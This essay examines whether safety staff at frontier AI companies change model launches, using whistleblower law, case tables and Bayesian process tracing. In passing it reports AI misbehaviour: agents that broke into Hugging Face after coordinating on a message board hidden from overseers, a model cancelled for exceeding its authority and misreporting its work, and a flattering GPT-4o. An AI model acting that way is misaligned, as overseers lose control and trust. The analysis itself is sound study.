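California's SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop frontier models. Their employer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly update their directors on what staff report through it.

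Under this law, an OpenAI evaluator who thought that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked required safeguards could have told the attorney general that the company was breaking its published framework. The evaluator would have been protected even if the company's reading of the framework later proved correct.

The law would have given less protection to the objectors in the best-known disputes. It doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers or outside safety organisations, which excludes an essay in The Atlantic and the kind of sharing that OpenAI alleges against the three researchers. It probably doesn't cover objections to adult mode either, because the feared harm was serious but didn't meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. California's older whistleblower law covers reports of suspected lawbreaking more generally, so it would help someone who believed a product broke child-protection rules.

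Protection in the European Union is wider. Since August 2026, its whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they sometimes protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But most safety staff at the leading developers work in the United States or Britain. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would make much of California's approach federal law. It would help employees in other states only if it included protections for them as well as duties to publish.

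All these laws mainly help a person after an employer has retaliated. A court can award damages or order the company to stop retaliating, often long after the disputed model has gone on sale.

### Launches after people left

| Who left | How and when | What they objected to | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Resigned, May 2024 | Safety losing out to products | GPT-4o's text version stayed on sale; its voice mode came out months later |
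| Beiermeister | Dismissed, January 2026 | Adult mode | OpenAI postponed it, then reportedly shelved it |
| Hitzig | Resigned, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | OpenAI went ahead |
| Coxon | Resigned, September 2026 | Irresponsible development at Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Dismissed, by 1 October 2026 | Corporate interests coming before safety | OpenAI agreed to embedded assessors in November |
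| Robinson | Resigned, by 3 October 2026 | The pace and culture of launches | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November |

Adult mode is the only case in which a company dropped the specific feature that a departing employee had opposed. Beiermeister's dismissal may have contributed to that decision by making the internal argument public, but OpenAI had delayed the feature once while she still worked there, and other employees shared her worries.

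Leike's resignation is a poor explanation for the delay to GPT-4o's voice mode, because OpenAI had already held the feature back at the launch on 13 May, before he announced he was leaving. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra came before both Robinson's essay and the news of the three dismissals. But Coxon resigned about two months before Anthropic's pause. During those months, a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety also called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and some of its remaining employees were arguing that its next models should never go on sale.

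## How can one tell whether safety staff caused a change?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before the company paused its general releases, but that doesn't show that his resignation caused the pause. To credit staff with a change, we have to ask whether the company would have launched the same model, on the same day, to the same people and with the same safeguards, if those staff had not worked there or had not objected.

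The answer can depend on which alternative we compare with what happened. GPT-4 would probably have behaved worse without its testers, but its launch date would probably have been the same whether or not any of them objected.

Leaders can also sincerely base a decision on a warning that doesn't change the outcome. Suppose evaluators alarm a chief executive, who limits a model to 50 customers, but the company only had enough chips to serve 50 anyway. The launch would have been about the same size without the warning. Conversely, if executives ignore a warning until someone sues, it may have taken both the warning and the lawsuit to change their decision.

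### Why the public record misleads

When an evaluator persuades a product team to fix a filter before launch, outsiders rarely hear about it. Staff who lose an argument have more reason to call a reporter. Suppose safety staff at one company raise 100 serious concerns, and leaders act on 60 and reject 40. If 5% of the accepted concerns and 30% of the rejected ones become public, outsiders learn of three that were accepted and 12 that were rejected. They would conclude that leaders act on 20% of serious concerns, when the actual figure is 60%.

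Companies distort the record in the other direction by overstating the role of safety, because they gain from appearing cautious. A company that holds back a model for commercial reasons can cite safety to impress customers, regulators and its own worried employees. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suited Sam Altman's public message at the time. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, noted that Altman had joined Dario Amodei and other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development.

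We can't assume that these biases cancel out, since nobody knows how large either one is and they affect different cases. Leaks tend to be about disputes that staff lost, and company announcements tend to be about large restrictions, so small fixes are missing from both.

### Other reasons a launch might change

Safety staff compete with at least seven other explanations:

- **A fault in the product.** OpenAI may have needed months of fine-tuning to make GPT-4 usable at all.
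- **Scarce computing power.** Anthropic was short of it when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview.
- **A security breach.** OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before the company paused some training.
- **Lawsuits.** Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions shortly before a trial.
- **Government pressure.** In August 2026 the White House was working on a framework for new models. A bill in Congress would have required companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend theirs, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.
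- **A rival's timing.** Anthropic kept its first Claude private until other companies had released chatbots.
- **Leaders who were already cautious.** OpenAI had predicted that it would publish less for safety reasons nearly a year before it withheld GPT-2.

Some of these causes work through safety staff, because a crisis can make executives listen to people they had been ignoring. The Hugging Face break-in was partly different, because staff could have warned only in general terms that models might escape. According to Fortune (2026), the AI agents involved had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know existed.

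### Testing causes within a single case

Political scientists have the same problem when they ask why a government passed a particular law. They can't rerun the event, and there may be too few similar events for statistics. Many use process tracing, which means gathering evidence about the steps that led to an outcome and asking which explanation fits them best.

Researchers use the term "hoop test" for a condition that must hold if a claim is true. If an objection caused a delay, staff must have raised it before leaders decided on the delay. Jan Leike's resignation fails this test as the cause of the delay to GPT-4o's voice mode, because OpenAI had already held the feature back when he resigned. Passing a hoop test proves little, since staff may also raise concerns about launches that change for other reasons.

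A smoking gun is evidence that nearly proves a claim, such as meeting minutes showing that a chief executive had approved a launch date and then dropped it because of the evaluators' report. Companies seldom publish such minutes, so failing to find them counts only slightly against the claim. Much of the public evidence is what researchers call a straw in the wind, which makes a claim only a little more or less plausible.

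The likelihood ratio measures how far evidence should move someone's belief in a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. The table uses invented probabilities and starts from a 50% belief that staff caused a delay.

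| Evidence | Chance if staff caused the delay | Chance if they didn't | New belief if it exists | New belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff raised the concern before the decision | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Minutes credit the staff's report | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

In the first row, the ratio is 95 to 60, or about 1.6, so even odds become 1.6 to 1, which is a belief of 61%. Learning that staff spoke up only after the decision would change the belief far more, cutting it to 11%. In the second row, finding the minutes would change the belief much more than not finding them.

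*Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) argues that researchers don't need the named tests, because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. It recommends comparing an explanation with specific rivals instead of with the possibility that it is false. In its example, detectives find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other possible killer is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it.

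They also treat testimony as showing only that someone made a statement, whether or not it is true. The researcher then asks how likely that person would be to say it under each explanation. A second source that repeats the first adds little, so ten articles based on one interview shouldn't count as ten pieces of evidence.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

There are three main explanations for OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The safety results may have decided it, in which case OpenAI would have released the model in October if it had passed. The model may have been a disappointing upgrade that OpenAI would have dropped anyway. Or OpenAI's leaders may have wanted to be seen holding something back after a summer of security incidents and before a planned share sale, and would have done so even with milder safety results. More than one explanation could be partly true, so the calculation below estimates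 only which was the main cause.

The best evidence is that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly blamed the model's failure to stay within its authority and report its work accurately. The table gives each explanation the same starting probability and includes a guess at how likely Jain would have been to make this statement if that explanation were true.

| Main cause | Starting belief | Chance of Jain's statement | New belief |
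|---|---|---|---|
| Safety results | 33% | 80% | 53% |
| Disappointing product | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| Wish to look cautious | 33% | 60% | 40% |

Jain's statement makes it much less likely that a disappointing product was the reason for the decision. But it does little to distinguish between the other two explanations, since a company that wanted to look cautious might well have its safety chief explain the decision.

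Fairfield and Charman suggest expressing likelihood ratios in decibels, as is done for loudness, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Jain's statement favours the safety results over a disappointing product as the explanation by 8 to 1, or about 9 decibels, but favours them over a wish to look cautious by only 8 to 6, or about 1 decibel. People generally can't hear a change in loudness smaller than about 3 decibels. Fairfield and Charman would call evidence decisive at roughly 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1.

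The result depends heavily on a guess about how often a company that only wanted to look cautious would make Jain's admission. Such a company could have said that it needed more time for testing, without admitting that its model deceived people. If it would make the admission only 20% of the time, the probability that safety results were the main cause rises to 73%. A useful debate about this case would therefore focus on how much the admission harmed OpenAI. Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that putting numbers on this kind of evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness".

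Other evidence changes the estimate a little. Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", which counts slightly against the idea that it was a poor product. A newspaper broke the story before OpenAI announced anything, which seems to be only weak evidence against a publicity motive, because OpenAI may have supplied the story, as it had first given Axios the news of GPT-6 Astra's delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 seven weeks later, although that model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one form of honesty. This is less surprising if OpenAI's leaders cancelled GPT-6.1 in response to the mood in September than if they applied a fixed standard.

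If the safety results were decisive, the people who produced them probably made a difference, because without their work OpenAI might have discovered the model's dishonesty only after launch. It is less clear that anyone had to press for the cancellation. OpenAI hasn't identified who made the decision, and Altman may have needed little persuading, since by August he was already saying that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios.

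### Claude Mythos Preview

There are two main explanations for why Anthropic restricted Mythos. One is that the company was short of computing power. The other, which MacRumors (2026) gives, is that the model can exploit the flaws it finds.

Anthropic chose organisations that could repair important software, which gives some support to the danger explanation. The support is limited because several of the named partners, such as Amazon and Microsoft, are also rich customers that a company short of chips might favour. The choice of more than 40 other organisations is harder to explain as favouring rich customers.

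The stronger protections on the June model are better evidence, because a company that lacked only chips would probably have sold the same model once it had enough. If the protections were four times as likely under the danger explanation as under the shortage explanation, a reader who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now be 80% confident that danger was the main reason.

Even so, the shortage might have kept the number of customers low that spring whatever the tests found. In that case, the findings about danger would have changed who received Mythos and how Anthropic protected the June model, but not how many people could use Mythos in April.

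The case for crediting safety staff is also weaker here than for GPT-6.1. The model found thousands of serious flaws, so ordinary engineers would probably have noticed its ability soon. Anthropic's leaders had also held back a model in 2022 without any known pressure from staff. A head of product, rather than a member of the safety staff, publicly explained why the June release was cautious. No public account describes an evaluator recommending the restriction or an executive resisting it.

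### Grading the cases

The last column of this table shows how strong the evidence is that safety staff caused the change. "Strong" means a dated result or a close comparison ties the change to their work. "Moderate" means their work fits the sequence of events, but so does at least one other possible cause. "Weak" means there is little evidence beyond their involvement, and "none" means the launch did not change or something else changed it.

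| Case | What changed | Who raised the issue | Who decided | Rival causes | Source quality | Link to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release in stages | Policy staff and research leaders | OpenAI's leaders | Cautious leaders; publicity | Company posts; good on dates | Moderate for the stages, weak for withholding it |
| LaMDA, 2020–22 | No general release | Reviewers | Executives | Reputation; search business | Former staff; testimony | Weak |
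| First Claude, 2022 | Months of delay | Amodei | Amodei | Cautious leader | Interviews with the company | Weak |
| GPT-4's behaviour | More refusals; fewer invented facts | Testers and safety staff | OpenAI | Ordinary product training | Company tests; few before-and-after figures | Strong |
| GPT-4's release date | A delay of weeks or months, probably | Testers; forecasters | OpenAI's leaders | Time needed to make it usable | Company account; inference | Weak |
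| Bing, 2023 | Nothing before launch | OpenAI staff | Microsoft | — | Press reports | None |
| Bard, 2023 | "Experiment" label | Two reviewers | Senior leaders | Label reportedly chosen months earlier | Anonymous staff; disputed | Weak |
| Meta's companions, 2024 | Ban on underage romantic characters | Child safety staff | Zuckerberg, according to staff | Zuckerberg may have agreed anyway | Internal messages; second-hand | Moderate |
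| GPT-4o, text | Nothing; fallback apparently unused | Preparedness team | Executives | — | Company and anonymous staff agree on the short window | None |
| GPT-4o, voice | Delay; new safeguards | Red teamers and safety staff | OpenAI | Unfinished product | Before-and-after tests | Strong for safeguards, moderate for delay |
| o3, 2025 | Nothing known | Some testers | Executives | — | Anonymous sources | None |
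| Flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | Withdrawal after launch | Expert testers, then users | OpenAI's leaders | Public complaints | Company account; staff interviews | None |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Stronger safeguards | Evaluators | Anthropic's leaders, under a written rule | Preparations already under way | Company reports; comparison with Sonnet 4 | Strong |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Three-week delay | Unknown | Altman | Unfinished work | Public posts | Weak |
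| Grok's image editing, 2025–26 | Limits after launch | X's safety teams, then the public | Managers | Outcry; regulators | Anonymous staff; public record | None |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Selected users only | Unknown | Anthropic | Scarce computing power; cautious leaders | Company account; press | Moderate |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Delay; limits on use | Evaluators | OpenAI's leaders, under a written rule | Break-in; share sale; government | Dated company posts | Strong |
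| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Cancellation | Evaluators | Unknown | Wish to look cautious; weak upgrade | Safety chief's statements; no scores | Moderate |
| Adult mode, 2026 | Postponed, then shelved | Policy chief, other staff and advisers | OpenAI's leaders | Investors; faulty age checks; new priorities | Press reports | Moderate |

The grade for GPT-6 Astra applies to the timing and safeguards of its release. While pausing some of the work, OpenAI said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), so the evaluators' findings didn't put the release itself in doubt for long.

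The gpt-oss grade may be too low. OpenAI's research head, Aidan Clark, publicly supported Altman's decision to delay the release, writing that "this one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). If Clark and Altman were already worried, safety staff may not have needed to object, though the worry may also have come from safety staff in the first place.

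OpenAI's decision to shelve ChatGPT's adult mode has too many plausible causes to credit it to any one of them. Staff and investors objected, and The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) adds unacceptable error rates in age checks and advisers' warnings that the feature could become a "suicide coach". OpenAI would probably have shelved the feature even if any one of the objectors had stayed silent.

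A strong grade depends partly on good records, so staff at a secretive company can't get one even if they have as much influence as evaluators at a company that publishes dated results.

### What interviews reveal

Reporters hear mostly about open conflicts. Academic researchers who interview staff anonymously also hear about ordinary work, and have found that many concerns never lead to conflict.

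Product managers usually have authority over a product and its schedule. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study of people who promote AI ethics inside technology companies, reports that its interviewees met resistance when their advice was likely to delay a launch. Teams often consulted them late, for example after training a model but before deploying it, when a small change is much easier to get than a new design.

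The interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) suggest that ethics staff have much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. The staff struggled to persuade product teams, partly because many of the harms were speculative and hard to quantify. One participant was frustrated that teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, and so would be unlikely to leak a complaint.

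In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), product managers described themselves as "guardrails" for responsible use, not as "gatekeepers". They relied on other teams to tell them about ethical problems. If anyone raised a concern at all, they often left the decision to more senior managers. When several teams shared responsibility without clear rules, often none of them acted.

Together, these studies suggest a common kind of failure in which an ethics specialist measures a problem and waits for the product manager to fix it, while the product manager assumes that someone else is dealing with it. Nobody overrules anyone, so there is no dispute to leak. The public record therefore omits these failures as well as successes that were never publicized, and the real success rate could be lower than the count of known disputes implies.

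Interviews also show that staff can have influence without objecting. Some ethics staff built automated tools that were as easy as possible to use, so that more product teams would adopt them. Such a tool could improve dozens of launches without anyone recording a changed decision.

These studies cover ethics work at technology companies. An evaluator who tests whether an AI model crosses a written threshold for weapons risks may have more power than the people in these studies. Interviewees can also misjudge their own influence. But researchers could do similar work at the leading AI developers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on anonymous interviews with current and former research scientists from such companies, including questions about deployment decisions. A study of safety staff could ask all of them about the same few launches,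 including uneventful ones, and compare their answers with product managers' answers.

### Records that would settle it

Interviews rely on memory, so dated documents would be better. For each major launch, the most useful ones would be:

- the launch plan before final testing, with the intended date, users and safeguards
- every recommendation from safety staff, including any that a manager removed
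- the decision, with its date, its reasons and the person who made it
- results from the same tests on the early and released versions
- forecasts of computing capacity and any legal advice that affected the plan

The first document matters most because it shows roughly what the company would have done without the safety staff's advice. Suppose a plan dated 1 September scheduled GPT-6.1 Astra for release on 10 October, evaluators recommended cancelling it on 20 September, and Altman cancelled it two days later, citing their results. The plan would be evidence against the explanation that the model was just a disappointing upgrade, since OpenAI had planned to sell it until the evaluators reported.

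Companies could manipulate such records. Executives who knew that outsiders would compare the plan with the launch could write down an unrealistically early date and later present an ordinary delay as caution. An embedded assessor could prevent some of this by keeping a copy of the plan from before testing began and checking whether engineers and sales staff were working towards the planned date.

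The records would also have to cover launches that went ahead unchanged. If a company published only the records of its most cautious decisions, outsiders would not know how many recommendations its leaders had rejected. Publishing the records a year later would protect most commercial secrets, since a model is usually out of date by then.

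## Does the record support doing safety work inside AI companies?

Someone who joins an AI company to make its models less dangerous is relying on five claims, which together make up the influence-from-inside argument:

- Insiders learn about dangers before other people do.
- The people who make decisions hear them.
- Some decisions change as a result.
- The changes last.
- The benefit is larger than whatever the insiders' work adds to the company's speed and reputation.

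For a warning to work, an evaluator must spot the danger early, be heard and change the decision, and the change must last. If each step has a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, all four happen only about 24% of the time. That could still justify a career if the danger is great enough, provided the work doesn't do more harm than good in the meantime.

### What defenders of inside work argue

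Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) makes a very modest case for doing safety work inside AI companies. Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, imagines a careless company in a hurry, where only ten employees are seriously worried about AI acting against its developers' wishes. They have little political capital, so their safety measures must use few resources and not get in anyone else's way. The best they can do is make it "easier for the company to let them do their thing than to fire them". They could gather evidence of danger, make it harder for a model to escape, and study how far people can trust it. Shlegeris writes that "ten is much better than zero", though the ten never stop a launch in his scenario.

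The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has become more cautious about influence as a reason to join an AI company. An earlier version of its advice, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed shaping a company's approach to governance, security and standards among the benefits. 80,000 Hours dropped this benefit in its August 2024 rewrite, *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024), and wrote that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it could be a bonus. Its general verdict on jobs at these companies is "it's complicated", but it still recommends some safety, governance and security roles because people in them get stronger models, more computing power and better information than they would outside.

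Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, defends his decision to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He had spent almost seven years writing about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for preventing that. But he also thinks leading developers can do some useful things that others can't, such as showing the industry how to test for danger and sharing credible evidence of it. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he isn't sure he made the right decision.

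### From a warning to a changed decision

Insiders usually get the first chance to notice a danger. OpenAI's evaluators saw GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability before any customer could use it, and the weapons experts who tested GPT-4 had access to it for months before launch. Benton (2026) warns in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

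But staff who get the first chance to find a problem can still miss it. OpenAI's own test of Astra showed none of the attacks on forbidden targets that British government testers saw. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff had also not noticed the message board that its agents shared.

Whether leaders take these warnings seriously is harder to judge, because they can listen politely and then do nothing. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. According to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of those interviews, staff complained that leaders listened carefully and promised to change but did not act. People who have left a company are more likely than others to feel ignored. Still, Meta's safety staff reportedly had a similar experience over parental controls.

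Safety staff do change some decisions. The best-documented cases changed how a model behaved, as with GPT-4, or its safeguards, as with GPT-4o's voice mode and Claude Opus 4. Evaluators also delayed GPT-6 Astra. There is no well-documented case of safety staff stopping a model that a determined chief executive wanted to release. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but nobody has described an executive resisting it. Someone considering safety work at an AI company therefore has much more precedent for improving launches than for preventing them.

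### Whether the changes last

A fault that testers help to remove from a model usually stays removed from that version, because the model keeps what it learned in training. Company rules are less durable. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause training, and OpenAI's promise of more testing time after GPT-4o reportedly lasted less than a year.

Leaders can usually undo a rule they made, and they have most reason to do so when it becomes expensive. In an interview quoted below Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his personal view of when to pause. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be part of building it. If the signs were ambiguous, he would first ask whether stopping would persuade governments or competitors to act, or would only get the company laughed at. He said he could not name a test result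 that would settle the matter. To persuade someone who thinks this way to pause, an evaluator needs either unusually clear evidence of danger or good reason to expect that governments or competitors would act in response.

Some changes outlast the people who pushed for them because others copy them. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework, so they could weaken their policies but not drop them.

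### Whether launches are the wrong measure

A count of the release decisions that safety staff changed leaves out much of what they produce. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, safety work at these companies often aims to influence future systems indirectly. An engineer who builds a better monitor may prevent several disasters without objecting to a release.

This is a good reply for monitoring and safeguards. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so blocking a launch would not have stopped them, but a better monitor might have. OpenAI's staff now have an alarm that can halt training, but a count of changed launches would not include it.

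The reply is weaker for research, because a discovery reduces danger only if someone uses it. Researchers also need computing power to make discoveries. Shlegeris sometimes imagines his ten people having 3% of the company's computing power. One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, thought this far too high. The commenter reasoned that ten people among a thousand researchers would start with 1% and probably end up with about 0.3%, since their work would be less useful to the company than other people's. Even OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had been publicly promised computing power, reportedly got only 1% to 2%. So 3% looks optimistic for ten people whom the company barely tolerates, though the commenter thought they could do useful work with 0.3%.

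The same commenter's bigger objection was that "approximately zero" useful safety measures leave everyone else's work undisturbed. Checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact might come close to being an exception. OpenAI has since accepted much more disruption, including monitoring that can interrupt paying customers. But it extended its monitoring after its models hacked another company, and ten employees with little political capital couldn't have counted on such an event.

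Secrecy can also limit the value of research. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* raises the possibility that a binding agreement will stop researchers from taking an important discovery outside the company. Before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, he negotiated terms on what he could publish. The company has to approve his public writing about his work there, but he can publish on anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A researcher who cannot get similar terms has a weaker case for joining.

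### What safety staff add to the company's speed and reputation

Making a model safer often makes it easier to sell. 80,000 Hours gives the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers widely regard this as an alignment technique, yet it has arguably sped up the whole field of AI. The fine-tuning that taught GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests also helped make it a usable product. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but notes that people who study the question disagree about which research does.

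The case against joining an AI company is simpler for most jobs outside safety. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* answers "always 'No'", on the grounds that these companies mainly produce research that brings dangerous machines closer. A software engineer who makes training runs faster contributes directly to that. An evaluator contributes much less, so the same answer needs more support for safety staff.

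80,000 Hours isn't convinced when applicants argue that someone else would take a harmful job if they declined it, partly because the company's first choice is probably better at the work than its second. The same argument would also reduce the credit an applicant could claim for good work. Suppose an evaluator would prevent ten serious faults and the next-best candidate would prevent eight. By taking the job, the evaluator prevents only two more, although a company short of talent might hire both. In fairness, an applicant who takes the runner-up into account when estimating the harm should also do so when estimating the benefits.

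Safety staff can also lend a company respectability. Carlsmith worried that his move would suggest more approval of Anthropic than he felt, and he wrote his post partly to correct that. Few employees publish their objections to a new employer at such length. Outside guests can feel used for this too. Huxiu writes that Anthropic invited religious thinkers to discuss its model's ethics but would not explain how their views affected its decisions, and that one guest suspected the company wanted a religious endorsement. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, extends the complaint to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good.

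Nobody has measured how much trust a company gains by employing people who worry about AI's risks. Anthropic gained some trust by holding back the first version of Claude. But there are limits to the trust a safety staff can bring. In November 2026, more than a thousand people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", despite its large safety staff.

Safety staff also often own shares in the company whose products they may need to delay. Carlsmith accepted Anthropic shares for the time being, partly so he could give money away and partly for personal reasons, and acknowledged the conflict of interest. Another Anthropic employee commented on his post that they hardly ever thought about the value of those shares when arguing for something commercially costly. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith raised the possibility of paying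 safety staff the same total amount in cash. That would remove the most direct conflict, though an employee could still fear losing a large salary.

### The call to leave, and the replies

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, asked people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, on an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues. Coxon said they had accepted the race and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

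OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra ten days earlier. That is some evidence that something inside a company can slow a release, but it doesn't refute Bengio, since his complaint is about the race as a whole and OpenAI released a new model seven weeks after the cancellation. Bengio also has an interest in the matter, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it lacked "time, and people like you". He was, though, offering them another place to work, as the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

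Daniel Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI led him to give up on having influence from the inside, because he no longer trusted the company's leaders and thought it was becoming harder for staff to publish research about risk. According to Huxiu, the eight people New York Magazine interviewed had also known about the dangers when they joined, but their trust in the leaders changed.

Losing trust in a company's leaders weakens the case for staying more than losing an argument does. An employee who loses an argument can try again with better evidence, but evidence is little use if the leaders can't be trusted to keep their promises. Another former OpenAI employee commented below Shlegeris's post that many policies safety people had pushed for, including some the commenter had pushed for, were mostly for show. If so, safety staff can persuade a company to adopt a policy without making anyone safer.

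No safety researcher at a leading company seems to have published a direct reply to Bengio, but Carlsmith had answered most of Bengio's points eleven months earlier. He agreed that restraining AI development was extremely important, but argued that people also need to learn how to make powerful systems safe, since a slowdown would be meant to give them time to do that. He also thought insiders could help restrain development by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. Benton describes another common reply, that if conscientious people stop, less conscientious ones will take their place.

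These replies apply better to some employees than to others. Bengio addressed his letter to researchers in general, and Coxon, whom he quotes, had worked on making models more capable. A company probably slows down a little when someone like Coxon leaves, but losing an evaluator removes a check on its launches and may not slow it down at all. If every worried evaluator followed Bengio's advice, people who worried less would do the testing.

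Benton chose a position between the two. He left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, arguing that outside checks could change the companies' incentives. METR soon had its own people working inside Anthropic. People can also stay and speak publicly. After Coxon resigned, key staff still at Anthropic endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply that week, but Coxon's departure was not the only cause. The companies' chief executives also drew attention to the risk by calling for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #81*.

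### When employees act together

OpenAI's employees have shown how much power they have as a group. In November 2023 the company's directors fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been honest with them. Most of the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman appeared willing to take them to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission would not have bound them. Within days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

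No group of safety staff has achieved anything comparable. The threat worked because almost everyone joined it, another employer was ready to hire them, and they would have been nearly impossible to replace. They also wanted the same thing as Altman. He would oppose a demand to postpone a profitable model, and many of the people needed to make the threat credible would lose income if it succeeded.

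The letter probably made things harder for safety staff. It helped remove directors who had been questioning Altman about safety reviews, and the Superalignment team lost Ilya Sutskever's help in arguing for chips. The employees who signed could have thought the directors had handled the firing badly or feared the company would collapse, so they were not necessarily against safety.

Collective pressure from employees may occasionally have made AI companies more cautious. The employee revolt at Google in 2018 may have helped produce the AI principles that executives later cited as a reason not to release a chatbot, and the risk of resignations may have contributed to OpenAI's training pause in 2026. Neither case is firm evidence that employees caused the restraint. Both suggest that a group of valuable staff can influence a company without a formal veto, and that it helps if they ask for a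 rule before anyone is committed to a launch date.

### The conditions under which insiders have done best

Five conditions recur in the cases where safety staff had some success. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Where it seems to have helped | Where it wasn't enough | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured finding | Claude Opus 4; GPT-6 Astra; probably GPT-6.1 Astra | A ChatGPT model that OpenAI released in August 2026 despite worse self-harm results | Good; several cases at two companies |
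| A rule set in advance | Claude Opus 4; GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI disputed what its rule required | Fairly good; two clear cases |
| A senior ally | The Superalignment team's chips, while Sutskever was active; Mira Murati's insistence on reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | xAI, where Devin Kim says he lost his job three days after briefing Elon Musk | Weak; two cases, neither a changed launch |
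| A recent incident | OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in | xAI, which fired Kim two months after Grok's antisemitic posts | Weak; one clear case |
| Outside scrutiny | Meta's companions; Grok's image editing; OpenAI's exit terms | o3, which OpenAI released within a week of critical press reports | Good for changes after a launch, weak for changes before one |

Measurement has the best support because the failures also fit the pattern. The testers who disliked the flattering version of GPT-4o had no score to weigh against the user trial. But a bad safety score doesn't always stop a release. In August 2026, OpenAI released a model with a worse safety score than its predecessor, then cancelled another, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. The Hugging Face break-in came before both decisions, so the difference is more likely due to the reassuring user trial that supported the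 August release.

Rules set in advance help mainly by shifting the burden of proof, as they did for Opus 4 and Astra. The effect of the rule is hard to separate from the effect of the measurement, since a threshold does nothing until someone runs a test. Astra's delay also followed an incident and happened under heavy scrutiny, so that case supports four of the conditions at once and can't show which mattered most.

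The claim that safety staff need a senior ally is plausible, but it rests largely on what a few members of one team told a reporter. At Google and xAI, the senior person closest to the safety staff reportedly weakened their objections, so an applicant can infer little from rank alone about how much a senior colleague would help.

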